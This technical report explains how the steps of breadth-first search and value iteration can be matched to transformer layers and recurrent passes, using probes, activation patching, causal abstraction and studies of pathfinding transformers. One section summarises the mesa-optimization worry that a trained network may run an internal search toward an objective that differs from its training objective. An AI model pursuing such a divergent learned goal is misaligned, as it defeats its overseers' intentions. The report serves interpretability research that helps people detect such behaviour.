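# Matching the Steps of a Search Algorithm to Network Layers and Recurrent Steps

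## Search steps, layers and recurrent steps

A search algorithm finds a solution, such as a route through a maze, by repeatedly extending a record of what it has found so far. A neural network also computes in stages, each working on the output of the one before. These stages may be successive layers or repeated passes through the same block of layers. Researchers who suspect that a trained network runs a search internally have to ask how the steps of the search match the stages of the network. Each layer may carry out one step of the search or several, training may settle on some other rate, or there may be no steady correspondence.

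Here, a *search step* is one repetition of the algorithm's update, and a *hop* is a move along one edge of a graph. Breadth-first search advances one hop per search step, while other algorithms advance more than one.

### Two algorithms that repeat one update

Breadth-first search explores a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them, outward from a starting node. Write s(k) for the set of nodes within k hops of the start. The set s(0) contains the start alone, and the algorithm then applies one rule over and over:

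s(k+1) = F(s(k), graph)

The function F keeps every node in the set and adds every node that a member has an edge to. The nodes added in the latest round form the *search frontier*. In the next round, the algorithm only has to check the edges of these nodes, since it has already followed the edges of the older members.

The example used throughout is a graph of nine nodes in a row, A to I, with one-way edges from A to B, B to C and so on up to I. The search starts at A, and the goal is I. The path forks at C, where a second edge leads to a node X. Another edge leads from X to Y, where the branch ends.

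| Round | Nodes added | Nodes in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | B | 2 |
| 2 | C | 3 |
| 3 | D, X | 5 |
| 4 | E, Y | 7 |
| 5 | F | 8 |
| 6 | G | 9 |
| 7 | H | 10 |
| 8 | I (the goal) | 11 |

A ninth round would change nothing, because no edge now leads out of the set. A state that an update leaves unchanged is a *fixed point* of that update, and a program can stop when it reaches one. A machine can do the work within a round in any order, and one with two processors could add D and X at the same time. The rounds themselves must run in sequence, because the algorithm cannot follow the edge from D to E before it has found D.

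The dead end also shows how a correct answer can mislead us about how far a network has searched. Suppose we test a network only on whether it chooses D or X at C. The branch through X ends in round five, when the search finds that Y has no outgoing edge. If every puzzle has a solution, the network can then choose D by elimination, without having searched anywhere near I.

Value iteration, the other standard case, works on a problem with states, actions and rewards (a Markov decision process). It computes for each state s a value V(s), the largest total reward obtainable from there on, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, one search step, or backup, is

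Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. The backup does a one-move lookahead from every state. It adds each action's reward to the discounted expected value of the next state and keeps the largest total. As n grows, Vₙ converges to the optimal values, which are the fixed point of the backup.

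Suppose that on the eight-edge chain the move from H to I earns a reward of 1, every other move earns nothing, and all values start at zero. The first backup gives H the value 1, the second gives G the value γ, and so on back to A, which gets the value γ⁷ on the eighth backup, or about 0.48 if γ is 0.9. X and Y remain at zero. Value iteration works from the goal towards the start, the opposite direction to breadth-first search, but it also needs eight repetitions to connect A with I. The choice at C is settled after five backups, when D first has a value above zero.

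### Layers, passes and effective depth

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A graph problem might reach it as a list of node names in pairs, one pair per edge, followed by the names of the start and the goal, and the network then has to output the next node on the route. At each token position the network holds a vector, and every layer adds something to it:

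hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

This running vector is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a network can in principle keep both the edge list and a growing set of reached nodes in the stream.

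Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network, then transforms the information at each position separately. In a typical language model, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, an output head called the *unembedding* turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

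In an ordinary, or *untied*, transformer, each layer has its own weights and runs once. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers. A *looped transformer* runs a block of layers repeatedly with the same weights, and each run is called a *pass*. If the block is a single layer, the formula above no longer needs the subscript on F, so it more closely resembles the rule for breadth-first search. The designer of an untied transformer fixes the number of layers before training, whereas the user of a looped transformer can run more passes after training. Unlike breadth-first search, however, the learned update is not guaranteed to have a fixed point at the right answer.

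*Effective depth* counts every layer evaluation in a forward computation, so it can be used to compare the two kinds. A block of four layers that runs for six passes has an effective depth of 24 but stores the weights of only four layers.

Tamar and colleagues built a network in which the correspondence holds by design. They noticed that a value-iteration backup on a grid has the same form as a convolution, the standard operation of image-processing networks, followed by a maximum. Each channel of the convolution holds the ratings for one action, the weights correspond to the discounted transition probabilities, and the maximum over channels gives the new values. Applying this layer K times performs K backups. They set K in proportion to the size of the grid so that information could travel from the goal to every other cell. *Transfer Value Iteration Networks* (2019) uses a similar module,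 in which the K repetitions share weights and give an effective depth of K. A transformer that learns from examples has no such correspondence built in, so investigators have to search for one that may not exist.

Depth limits how many operations can run in sequence. All token positions go through a layer at the same time, so whatever attention brings to one position in layer 5 is available to other positions only from layer 6 on. A wider layer does more work in parallel, but none of that work can use a result computed at another position in the same layer. Each layer is itself a short, fixed sequence of attention followed by a perceptron. If each layer performed exactly one round of breadth-first search, a six-layer untied transformer would reach G, two hops short of the goal, I, while a looped transformer with a one-layer block would reach I in eight passes.

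The assumption of one hop per layer may well be wrong. A layer might cover more than one hop, for instance by doubling the distance at each step, and some layers may do preparatory work, such as bringing together the two ends of each edge from neighbouring tokens. The limit also applies only to a single run of the network. A language model runs again for every token it produces, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains, so a model that writes out B, C and D before reaching node I can use those tokens as a record of how far it has got.

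### The question in work on learned optimization

Interest in whether networks search internally owes much to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered whether training might produce a network that runs its own optimization algorithm. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A trained network of this kind is a *mesa-optimizer*. They worry that its objective might differ from the one used in training. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to head for red things, in which case it would still navigate well in a maze with blue doors but go to the wrong place.

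This definition of an optimizer concerns internal structure, so good behaviour cannot establish whether a system is one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably without searching for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues also gave reasons to expect search in some networks more than in others. A general procedure for finding a path through any maze is shorter to specify than a list of every turn through one long maze, so a training process that favours compact solutions might arrive at the general procedure even if it only ever saw the one maze. Weight sharing also favours compactness, and recurrence gives a network more time to finish a computation. A penalty on running time instead favours rules of thumb worked out in advance during training. These arguments were theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues chose not to offer experimental examples.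 They conceded that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was an optimizer without a precise definition of the term or good ways to look inside networks.

A claim that specifies layers is easier to check. If a network runs breadth-first search on the example, its internal state should contain the set A, B, C, D, X after a particular layer or pass, and the same set with E and Y added after a later one. A researcher who cannot say where these sets appear can describe the network's answers but not yet a search that produces them. Even a complete account would not resolve all of the original worry, because the objective of such a search might be nothing more than the goal node in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues themselves thought it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

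### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

Researchers rely largely on three techniques to locate search steps. One is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal state, such as whether D is in the reached set, given the residual stream after layer 3. High accuracy shows that the state carries the information, but not that the network uses it, a limitation Belinkov (2021) emphasizes in *Probing Classifiers*. With graphs, the residual stream may also carry the edge list, and a powerful enough probe could run the search on that list itself. Belinkov discusses a control, due to Hewitt and Liang, in which the same probe is trained on random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those, its accuracy comes from memorization, to which non-linear probes are more prone than linear ones.

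The *logit lens* applies the network's own output head to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens the network would predict from that state. Decoding D, E and F after three successive layers would suggest a search moving along the chain. Failing to decode them would prove little, since middle layers may store nodes in a form that the output head cannot decode. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens worked poorly on several families of language models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their variant, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer and gives more reliable predictions.

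*Activation patching* changes a network's internal state, whereas probes and the logit lens only read it. The researcher runs the network on one prompt, saves part of its internal state, substitutes it for the corresponding part during a run on a second, similar prompt, and sees how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the swap matters. Copying part of the state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether that part is enough to restore the answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the right answer depends on the part being replaced. These tests can disagree. For example, if a later layer needs two pieces of information together, restoring either one alone has no effect, but corrupting either one ruins the result. If the network has a backup component, corrupting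 the main one can make it look less important than it is. The results hold only for the kinds of prompt used in the experiment.

A successful patch also does not show what the replaced state represented. To argue that it held the search frontier after round three, a researcher has to predict what the network will answer when that frontier is replaced with one from a different graph. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a network implements an algorithm, turns such predictions into a test.

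## What it means for a network to carry out each search step

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple procedure correctly describes a more complicated system. It treats both as sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. For breadth-first search, the variables are the graph, the sets s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on, and the answer. For a network, they are the activations, meaning the numbers at every layer and token position. The network carries out the algorithm if we can match the algorithm's variables to activations so that changing a variable, such as s(2), has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

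### Swapping in an intermediate result

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three digits. Suppose we guess that it adds the first two, stores the subtotal at some location, and then adds the third. We run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the vector at that location, then run it on 1, 2, 3 and put the saved vector in the same place. If the guess is right, the subtotal is now 9, the third digit is still 3, and the network outputs 12. Without the swap, it outputs 6 for 1, 2, 3 and 15 for 4, 5, 6. This operation is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the guessed algorithm determines the exact output each swap should produce. The input that receives the vector is the *base*, and this report calls the input that supplies it the *donor*.

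In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give the general definition. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and puts any network variables it does not need in a leftover group. It also needs functions, here called *readout maps*, that translate the numbers in each group into a value of the matching variable. Write τ for all the readout maps together. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every change i to the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm,

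τ(network state under i) = algorithm state under ω(i)

The equation covers every aligned variable as well as the output. Trained networks seldom satisfy it exactly, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. This score compares only final answers. If the donor is always the same input as the base, the score equals ordinary accuracy, so a high score means little unless the pairs were well chosen. Causal scrubbing, which researchers have used on a transformer trained to find paths in trees, fits the same framework.

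Suppose a network must answer whether the search from A in the example graph reaches I within six rounds. The right answer is no, because the search has only reached G by then. The donor prompt has the same goal, but its search starts at D and its graph lacks the edge from F to G. Its s(2) is D, E, F, and its answer is also no. If the donor's s(2) is put into the base run, the search should add G in round three, because the base graph has the edge from F to G. It should then add H in round four and I in round five, which changes the answer to yes. A yes would be hard to explain unless the network continued the search from the donor's set over the base graph's edges.

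The swap must leave the edge list unchanged. A transformer computes everything after layer 2 from the residual stream at that depth, so replacing the whole stream at every position would always produce the donor's answer, whatever algorithm the network ran. The alignment therefore has to specify which part of the stream holds the set.

### Adding a schedule

For a repeated update, the alignment also needs a *schedule*. Write d(k) for the depth at which the network holds s(k), and rₖ for the readout map at that depth. The alignment then makes two claims for every k:

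rₖ(aligned part of the state at depth d(k)) = s(k)

network answer on graph G, with the donor's part k swapped in = finish(k, s′(k), G)

Here s′(k) is the donor's set, and finish(k, s, G) is the answer the algorithm gives if it resumes after round k with the set s on graph G. A probe can test only the readout equation, and the swap equation adds the causal claim.

The final answer is a coarse measure, especially when it can only be yes or no. A stricter test also checks the next set. After the swap above, the readout at depth d(3) should give D, E, F, G. Geiger and colleagues also define a recursive version of the swap, where the inserted value comes from a run that already contains a swap. A researcher could take the set D, E, F, G from the altered run, insert it into a run on a third graph, and check that the search continues correctly.

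*Causal Abstraction* includes an iterative algorithm, bubble sort, which repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order. The full model has a variable for every comparison and for the partly sorted list after each pass. Geiger and colleagues remove the comparisons, then merge the lists from all the passes and keep only the values they settle on. The resulting model turns an unsorted list into a sorted one, and any correct sorting algorithm would fit it. The intermediate sets in breadth-first search can be removed in the same way, so someone who reports that a network "does breadth-first search" without giving a schedule may be claiming only that it gets the right answers.

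### What different schedules claim

The table applies five kinds of schedule to the eight-round search from A to I.

| Schedule | Depth at which the network holds s(k) | Depth at which it reaches I | Sets that must exist between layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per layer | k | 8 | s(1) to s(8) |
| Three layers per step | 3k | 24 | s(1) to s(8), one after every third layer |
| Two steps per layer | k/2, for even k | 4 | s(2), s(4), s(6), s(8) |
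| Token positions at different steps | Varies by position | Varies by position | Pieces of each set, at several depths |
| Idle depth after the search (12 layers) | k, up to 8 | 8 | s(1) to s(8), with s(8) still there after layer 12 |

A schedule of one search step per layer is the easiest to refute, because it predicts a particular set after every layer. A common variation first allows a fixed number of layers to prepare the input, for example by joining the two ends of each edge. With two such layers, s(k) appears after layer k + 2.

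When each step takes three layers, the claim does not specify what the intervening layers compute, just as the bubble sort model omits the comparisons. Those layers might first mark the edges that leave the current set and then collect the nodes at the far ends. It is also hard to tell when the network computes a step, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. A probe may find s(2) at every depth from layer 6 to the end. Swaps locate the step more precisely. Replacing s(2) after layer 6 should change s(3), but replacing it after layer 9 should not, because the network has computed s(3) by then.

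If a layer performs two steps, the update from one layer to the next is F applied twice, so s(3) need not exist between layers. It might appear inside a layer, between the attention and the perceptron, or the network might add everything within two hops at once. Tests at the layer boundaries cannot separate these possibilities, so distinguishing "two rounds of breadth-first search per layer" from "one round of a two-hop search per layer" requires looking inside the layer.

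Different token positions may finish their part of a search step at different layers. For example, a network could store the set of reached nodes across the prompt, with a mark at each node's position showing whether the search has reached it. The marks for B and C might be ready after layer 2 and the mark for D only after layer 5. An alignment can allow for this, because a group of network variables may span several layers, but the swap must then replace each mark at its own layer. A swap at a single layer would mix the base's set with the donor's, so a wrong answer would be poor evidence that the network doesn't carry out the search.

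The example search has reached its fixed point by the end of layer 8, so on normal inputs the set stays the same whether the remaining layers keep applying F or have stopped searching. A swap can distinguish the two cases. If a donor run's graph ends at C, its final set is A, B, C, and we can insert that set into the 12-layer base run after layer 8. The last four layers will then add nodes as far as G if they still apply F, but will leave the set unchanged if they have stopped searching.

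### A schedule that runs backwards

Suppose probes find s(3) after layer 4 but s(2) only after layer 6. Geiger and colleagues call one variable a parent of another if changing it, with all the rest fixed, can change the other's value. In breadth-first search, s(2) is a parent of s(3) because changing s(2) from A, B, C to D, E, F changes the result of round three from A, B, C, D, X to D, E, F, G. In the network, making the same change after layer 6 cannot affect s(3) at layer 4, which has already run, so the alignment fails.

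A valid schedule therefore needs d(k) < d(k+1) for every k. The depths cannot be equal, because two separate parts of the residual stream cannot affect each other until another layer runs. The same argument applies to the passes of a looped network, but not across generated tokens, because layer 4 of the run after a new token can use whatever layer 6 of the previous run contributed to that token.

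The probes in this example may still have found something real. The network may, for example, run a different algorithm that searches backwards from the goal, I. This search finds H first and B last, so its steps look reversed to a researcher who numbers them by distance from A. If the researcher renumbers them by distance from I, the steps are in order and the researcher can test the schedule as usual.

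The network may also compute the same information twice. Breadth-first search finds the goal before it has determined the route, and a program typically then recovers the route by tracing back from I to A. A network that did this would compute s(2) early, use it to find s(3), and later return to the same nodes in reverse order. Swapping the early copy of s(2) should change s(3), while swapping the later copy should change only the route.

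The remaining possibility is that the probe's readout is faulty. s(2) may be present earlier in a form the probe cannot decode, or the probe may be computing s(2) itself from the edge list at layer 6. A stronger or weaker probe might then reverse the apparent order. Whichever explanation is right, the original claim that the s(2) found after layer 6 led to the s(3) found after layer 4 is false.

### Value iteration networks

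In a value iteration network, the architecture fixes the schedule. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) writes out the repeated layer in a form that, with c for a cell of the grid, a for an action and u for an offset to a neighbouring cell, becomes

Qₖ(c, a) = Σᵤ [ Wᴿ(a, u) R(c + u) + Wⱽ(a, u) Vₖ₋₁(c + u) ]

Vₖ(c) = maxₐ Qₖ(c, a)

The convolution computes the sum by sliding a small table of weights, the kernel, over the reward map R and the previous value map Vₖ₋₁. After k recurrences, the network holds Vₖ, which can be read directly from the value map. Replacing Vₖ₋₁ with a donor run's values must make the network finish as its own update would from those values. No experiment is needed to establish this, because the previous values affect the next ones only through that update. The open question is whether the learned update is a backup for the right problem.

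In their reinforcement learning experiments, Tamar and colleagues set the number of recurrences, K, to 10 for 8 × 8 maps and 20 for 16 × 16 maps. The agent could move in four directions, so opposite corners of an open 16 × 16 grid are 30 moves apart, and 20 exact backups could not carry information between them. But a 3 × 3 kernel also has weights for the diagonal neighbours, and if the trained network uses them, information can cross the grid in 15 recurrences. A recurrence therefore need not correspond to one move of the agent, even when it has the form of one backup.

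The kernel causes a deeper mismatch. It is the same at every cell, which makes the learned transition probabilities translation-invariant, as *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out. The network therefore cannot represent that a move to the right works in an open corridor but fails beside a wall. Tamar and colleagues knew this, and found that their network compensated through its learned reward map, which was very negative at obstacles, positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The network was therefore not doing value iteration on the actual map, because its planning treated walls as cells that could be entered at a large penalty. It still reached the goal on 97% of 28 × 28 maps, against 74.2% for an ordinary convolutional network.

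Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, note that the kernel weights in a value iteration network need not be probabilities or sum to one. An exact backup with a discount below 1 brings any two value maps closer together, so repeating it leads to a single fixed point. Convergence to a single fixed point is not guaranteed when the weights are unrestricted.

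These flaws matter more as routes get longer. On 35 × 35 mazes, Wang and colleagues found that the original design never succeeded on routes longer than 60 steps, and adding layers did not clearly help. Their version computes a separate kernel for each cell from the local map, so that it can account for walls, and forces the weights of each kernel to be positive and sum to one. They trained it with as many as 5,000 layers. On 100 × 100 mazes, it succeeded on 99.6% of routes of 600 to 1,200 steps and 88.7% of routes of 1,200 to 1,800 steps. The original design and two other variants scored zero on both. One of those variants, Highway VIN, can be trained with up to 300 layers. On 35 × 35 mazes, it succeeded on 54.4% of routes of 200 to 300 steps, compared with 99.8% for the new design.

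Their training method also takes account of the schedule. The team added an error signal at intermediate layers, but only at layers at least as deep as the route is long. A maze with a 200-step solution therefore trains the network to have the right move by about layer 200 and keep it afterwards, which is a schedule with idle depth. When the team applied the signal to every layer regardless of route length, the network did worse than with no intermediate signal. This would be expected if each layer moves information by about one cell, because the signal would then train some layers to give the right move before information about the goal had reached them. The method requires the length of the shortest route for every training maze.

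### Freedom in the schedule and the readout

An ordinary trained transformer has no built-in value map, so researchers have to search for the alignment. The more choices they leave open, the more candidate alignments they can try, and the more likely the best one is to score well by chance. There are 495 ways to place s(1) to s(8) at increasing depths in a 12-layer network, with one set per layer. Researchers may also choose the token positions, the part of each vector to use, and a separate readout for every set.

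Considering too few possible alignments can also be misleading. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe a tiny network that computes "p and q" perfectly. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, so each unit contains some of both. If the base is "false, true" and the donor is "true, true", swapping p changes the algorithm's output to true, but swapping the unit that supposedly holds p leaves the network's output false. If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before the swap and undo the rotation afterwards, every swap works. The variables align with directions in the hidden space rather than with single neurons. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns such a rotation by gradient descent. On a harder task, judging whether two pairs of objects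 are both equal or both unequal, it found an alignment with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

They also found a case in which a perfect score was easy to misread. In a language model that appeared to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", the aligned part of the state held the identities of the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same misreading could put a search schedule off by one step. A vector that contains s(2) and all the edges leaving s(2) determines s(3), so swapping that vector would have the same effects as swapping s(3), even though the network had not yet taken the third step.

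Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the learned transformation can be any invertible function, not just a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, in the sense that researchers normally test, under four further conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
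- no layer gives two inputs the same hidden state;
- every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output;
- the network has groups of neurons that can match the order of the algorithm's variables.

The condition on order rules out backward schedules but does not distinguish between forward ones. If the other conditions hold, an accurate pathfinding network with enough layers aligns with breadth-first search both at one step per layer and at two layers per step.

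Their experiments went further than the theorem by finding alignments even in networks that could not do the task. With a flexible non-linear map, a small network with random weights reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on the equality task. They also tested Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one named person gives something to another. The algorithm determines the order of the names, then outputs the recipient. Only the two largest models learned to name the recipient, yet the alignment was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

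Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Networks may well store some information non-linearly, so a linear map can miss a variable that the network does represent, but a flexible map can perform the computation attributed to the network. They see no principled way to choose between the two errors. However, their proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and that map could be extremely overfitted. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly.

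### Spurious pathways

The problem remains even if researchers use only linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how linear maps can create a false variable. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model has a direction (a particular combination of activations) that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. It also has an added neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing. Suppose a researcher defines a "variable" as the direction halfway between these two. Swapping its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can make the verb plural. The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb's number, even though the gender neuron is disconnected.

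A *parasite feature* links one direction that separates the inputs to another, causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always create this link if both directions exist and the inputs are separated widely enough. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then produced the gender effect in an unmodified model, Pythia-1b. Each of their maps was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two dimensions, which made it barely more flexible than the maps in distributed alignment search. The other main experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether the ones digits carry. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one that changed the tens digit as predicted.

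Two checks suggested that it was spurious. First, the team moved the model's state to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. For a genuine variable, whether the subject is singular or plural in ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions lined up. Second, the team deleted the two dimensions from the model, and its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The team acknowledges that the deletion test is not conclusive, because models can compensate for missing parts.

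Researchers disagree about when a swap is misleading. Makelov and colleagues argued that it is misleading if it relies on directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation can overlap with such directions, so relying on them doesn't by itself make a swap misleading. The definition in *Parasite Features* avoids this dispute by requiring only that the two directions be causally unrelated. However, Sutter and colleagues define "unrelated" informally and give sufficient conditions rather than a complete test.

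Search algorithms offer many opportunities for spurious matches. The edge list alone may provide a direction that separates graphs in which D is within three hops from those in which it is not. Another direction may raise the score of D as an answer. A map that combined the two would appear to have found the entry for D in s(3), even if the network had never computed that set.

### Making the claim harder to satisfy

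The simplest protection is to restrict the readout before looking at the results. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise explicitly trading off the map's complexity against its accuracy. For a looped network, a researcher can also require the same readout to work on every pass. The block has the same weights each time, so if it applies the same update to the set, it should be able to read the set in the same format each time. A readout fitted on passes 1 to 4 and tested on passes 5 to 8 is much less able to produce the later sets if the network doesn't store them.

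A schedule should also be compared with a deliberately wrong one. If the claim is that the network holds s(3) after layer 3, the researcher can fit the same kind of map to s(4) at that depth, with the same amount of data, and compare the scores on swaps for which s(3) and s(4) predict different answers. If the shifted schedule does equally well, the result doesn't show which step the layer has reached. *Parasite Features* describes a comparable case in arithmetic. The direction that separated carrying from non-carrying sums could be used to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no theory of carrying predicts.

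The test graphs for a search should differ from those used to fit the map, with unfamiliar node names, different branches and longer routes. The failure on new names in the Pythia experiment shows how much this can matter. Checking sets that played no part in the fitting also helps. A map trained only to produce the right final answer might pass by steering the output directly, but there would then be no particular reason to expect it to produce D, E, F, G at the next scheduled depth.

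A network that passes all these tests may still be running a different algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026) explain in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that agreement with a proposed algorithm is necessary but does not guarantee that the network implements it. They propose comparing networks with each other instead. They built transformers that used six known procedures to check whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 variants of each. Their measure is high when two networks' internal states are as similar to each other as those of variants that share a procedure. It was high for networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 among the four procedures based on sorting, and fell to 0.01 between those and the two based on counting. The method is not specific to permutations, so a researcher could build reference networks that search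 from the start, from the goal, or two hops at a time, and see which one a trained pathfinder most resembles.

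## One search step per layer

An ordinary transformer can learn to perform roughly one search step per layer without being designed to. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and worked out how it did so.

Each puzzle is a binary tree of 16 nodes, in which a node has at most two children. The goal is a leaf, a node with no children. The prompt lists the 15 edges, each as a parent token followed by a child token, and ends with the goal and the root. The network must write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

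The first node of the answer is often the hardest to predict. If the root has two children, only one leads to the goal, and the network can't tell which from the edges near the root. Working up from the goal is easier because every node except the root has exactly one parent, so there are no choices to make. But the network has to output the path starting from the root, so it must trace the path up from the goal internally before it outputs anything.

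The network has six layers that do not share weights, with one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers per token and 1.2 million weights in total. After training on 150,000 random trees with shuffled edge lists, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. The training set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so memorized answers cannot explain the score.

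### Climbing from the goal

The first layer prepares the input. The layer's attention head copies each parent token into the position of the child token just after it, so that one position holds both ends of the edge. The same head copies the goal into the final position, where the network predicts the next node.

Linear probes support both claims. Brinkmann and colleagues report the probes' F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect probe. At the child tokens, the score for identifying the edge rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. The score for identifying the goal at the positions along the path rose from 0.03 to 1.00. At the parent tokens, the edge probe scored only 0.19 after layer 1, because the child token comes later in the prompt.

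From the second layer on, attention heads move the search from a node to its parent. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, then copies information from the positions that match best. Here the query is the node the search has reached and the keys are the child ends of the edges, so the head finds the edge whose child is that node and copies the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call such a head a *deduction head* and the whole procedure *backward chaining*. A deduction head is the reverse of an induction head, a common component of language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it.

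Layer l writes the node l − 1 edges above the goal into the final position. If s(k) stands for the goal and its first k ancestors, then d(k) = k + 1, so the first layer prepares and each later layer performs one search step. Six layers can therefore climb five edges. When the current node is only four edges above the goal, the climb ends at layer 5 and the sixth head does not act as a deduction head. After the network outputs a node, it copies the goal into the new final position and climbs again, with one fewer edge to cover.

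This is a very simple form of search, because the path up has no branches for the network to compare and the search frontier never holds more than one node. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025), which repeats the experiment, contrasts the climb with a full search such as breadth-first search.

*Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the project, provides causal evidence about the first step. The researchers ran a similar network on pairs of prompts with the same tree but different goals, and swapped the state at the goal's position. Swapping it before the first layer strongly affected which branch the network chose, but swapping it after that layer had little effect, as we would expect if the first head had already copied the goal elsewhere.

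Brinkmann and colleagues also examined the weights of the first two heads and found the matching rules described above. The perceptrons between layers made this analysis intractable for the later heads, so the evidence for those comes mainly from causal scrubbing.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* tests an explanation of a network by replacing activations in a way that should leave performance unchanged if the explanation is right. The replacements come from another input on which the variable has the same value, whereas an interchange intervention inserts a different value and should produce a new answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

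The goal in the example graph is I. According to the schedule, the fourth head writes F, which is three edges above I. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a second tree in which F is also three edges above the goal but the rest may differ, then copies the head's output from that run into the first. If the output represents only F, the network should perform as well as before.

Brinkmann and colleagues applied this test to each head and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

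share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L is the test loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. L_model is the loss of the intact network, and L_random is the loss of a network that gives every token the same score. A result of 100% means the swap did not increase the loss, and zero means the network did no better than guessing. The result can also be negative, because a confident wrong answer has a higher loss than a guess.

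For paths of up to five edges, the network recovered close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the schedule still explained most of the behaviour of the first four heads. But swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so those heads must do something other than climb when the goal is far away.

A head whose output the network never used would also pass causal scrubbing, because swapping that output would change nothing. Redwood Research warns that the method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and that it may fail to reject an incomplete explanation. The scrubbing experiment shows that a head's output contains little relevant information beyond the expected node, but it does not test whether the next head would follow a different node. A stricter test would replace F with X at layer 4 and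 check that layer 5 then climbs to C, the parent of X.

### Paths longer than five edges

A path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, three times what a single climb can cover. The network handles longer paths partly by running several climbs at once. For these climbs it uses positions whose content is no longer needed, such as commas and parent tokens, since layer 1 has already copied the parents to the child positions. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*.

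In layer 1, each register token copies a node from the prompt, and the deduction heads then climb from that node just as they climb from the goal. The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the goal cannot influence where they start. Each tends to start from its own particular node. For example, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6, but it uses another node if node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the prompt. Since the node numbers are random, starting from node 6 amounts to starting from a random point in the tree.

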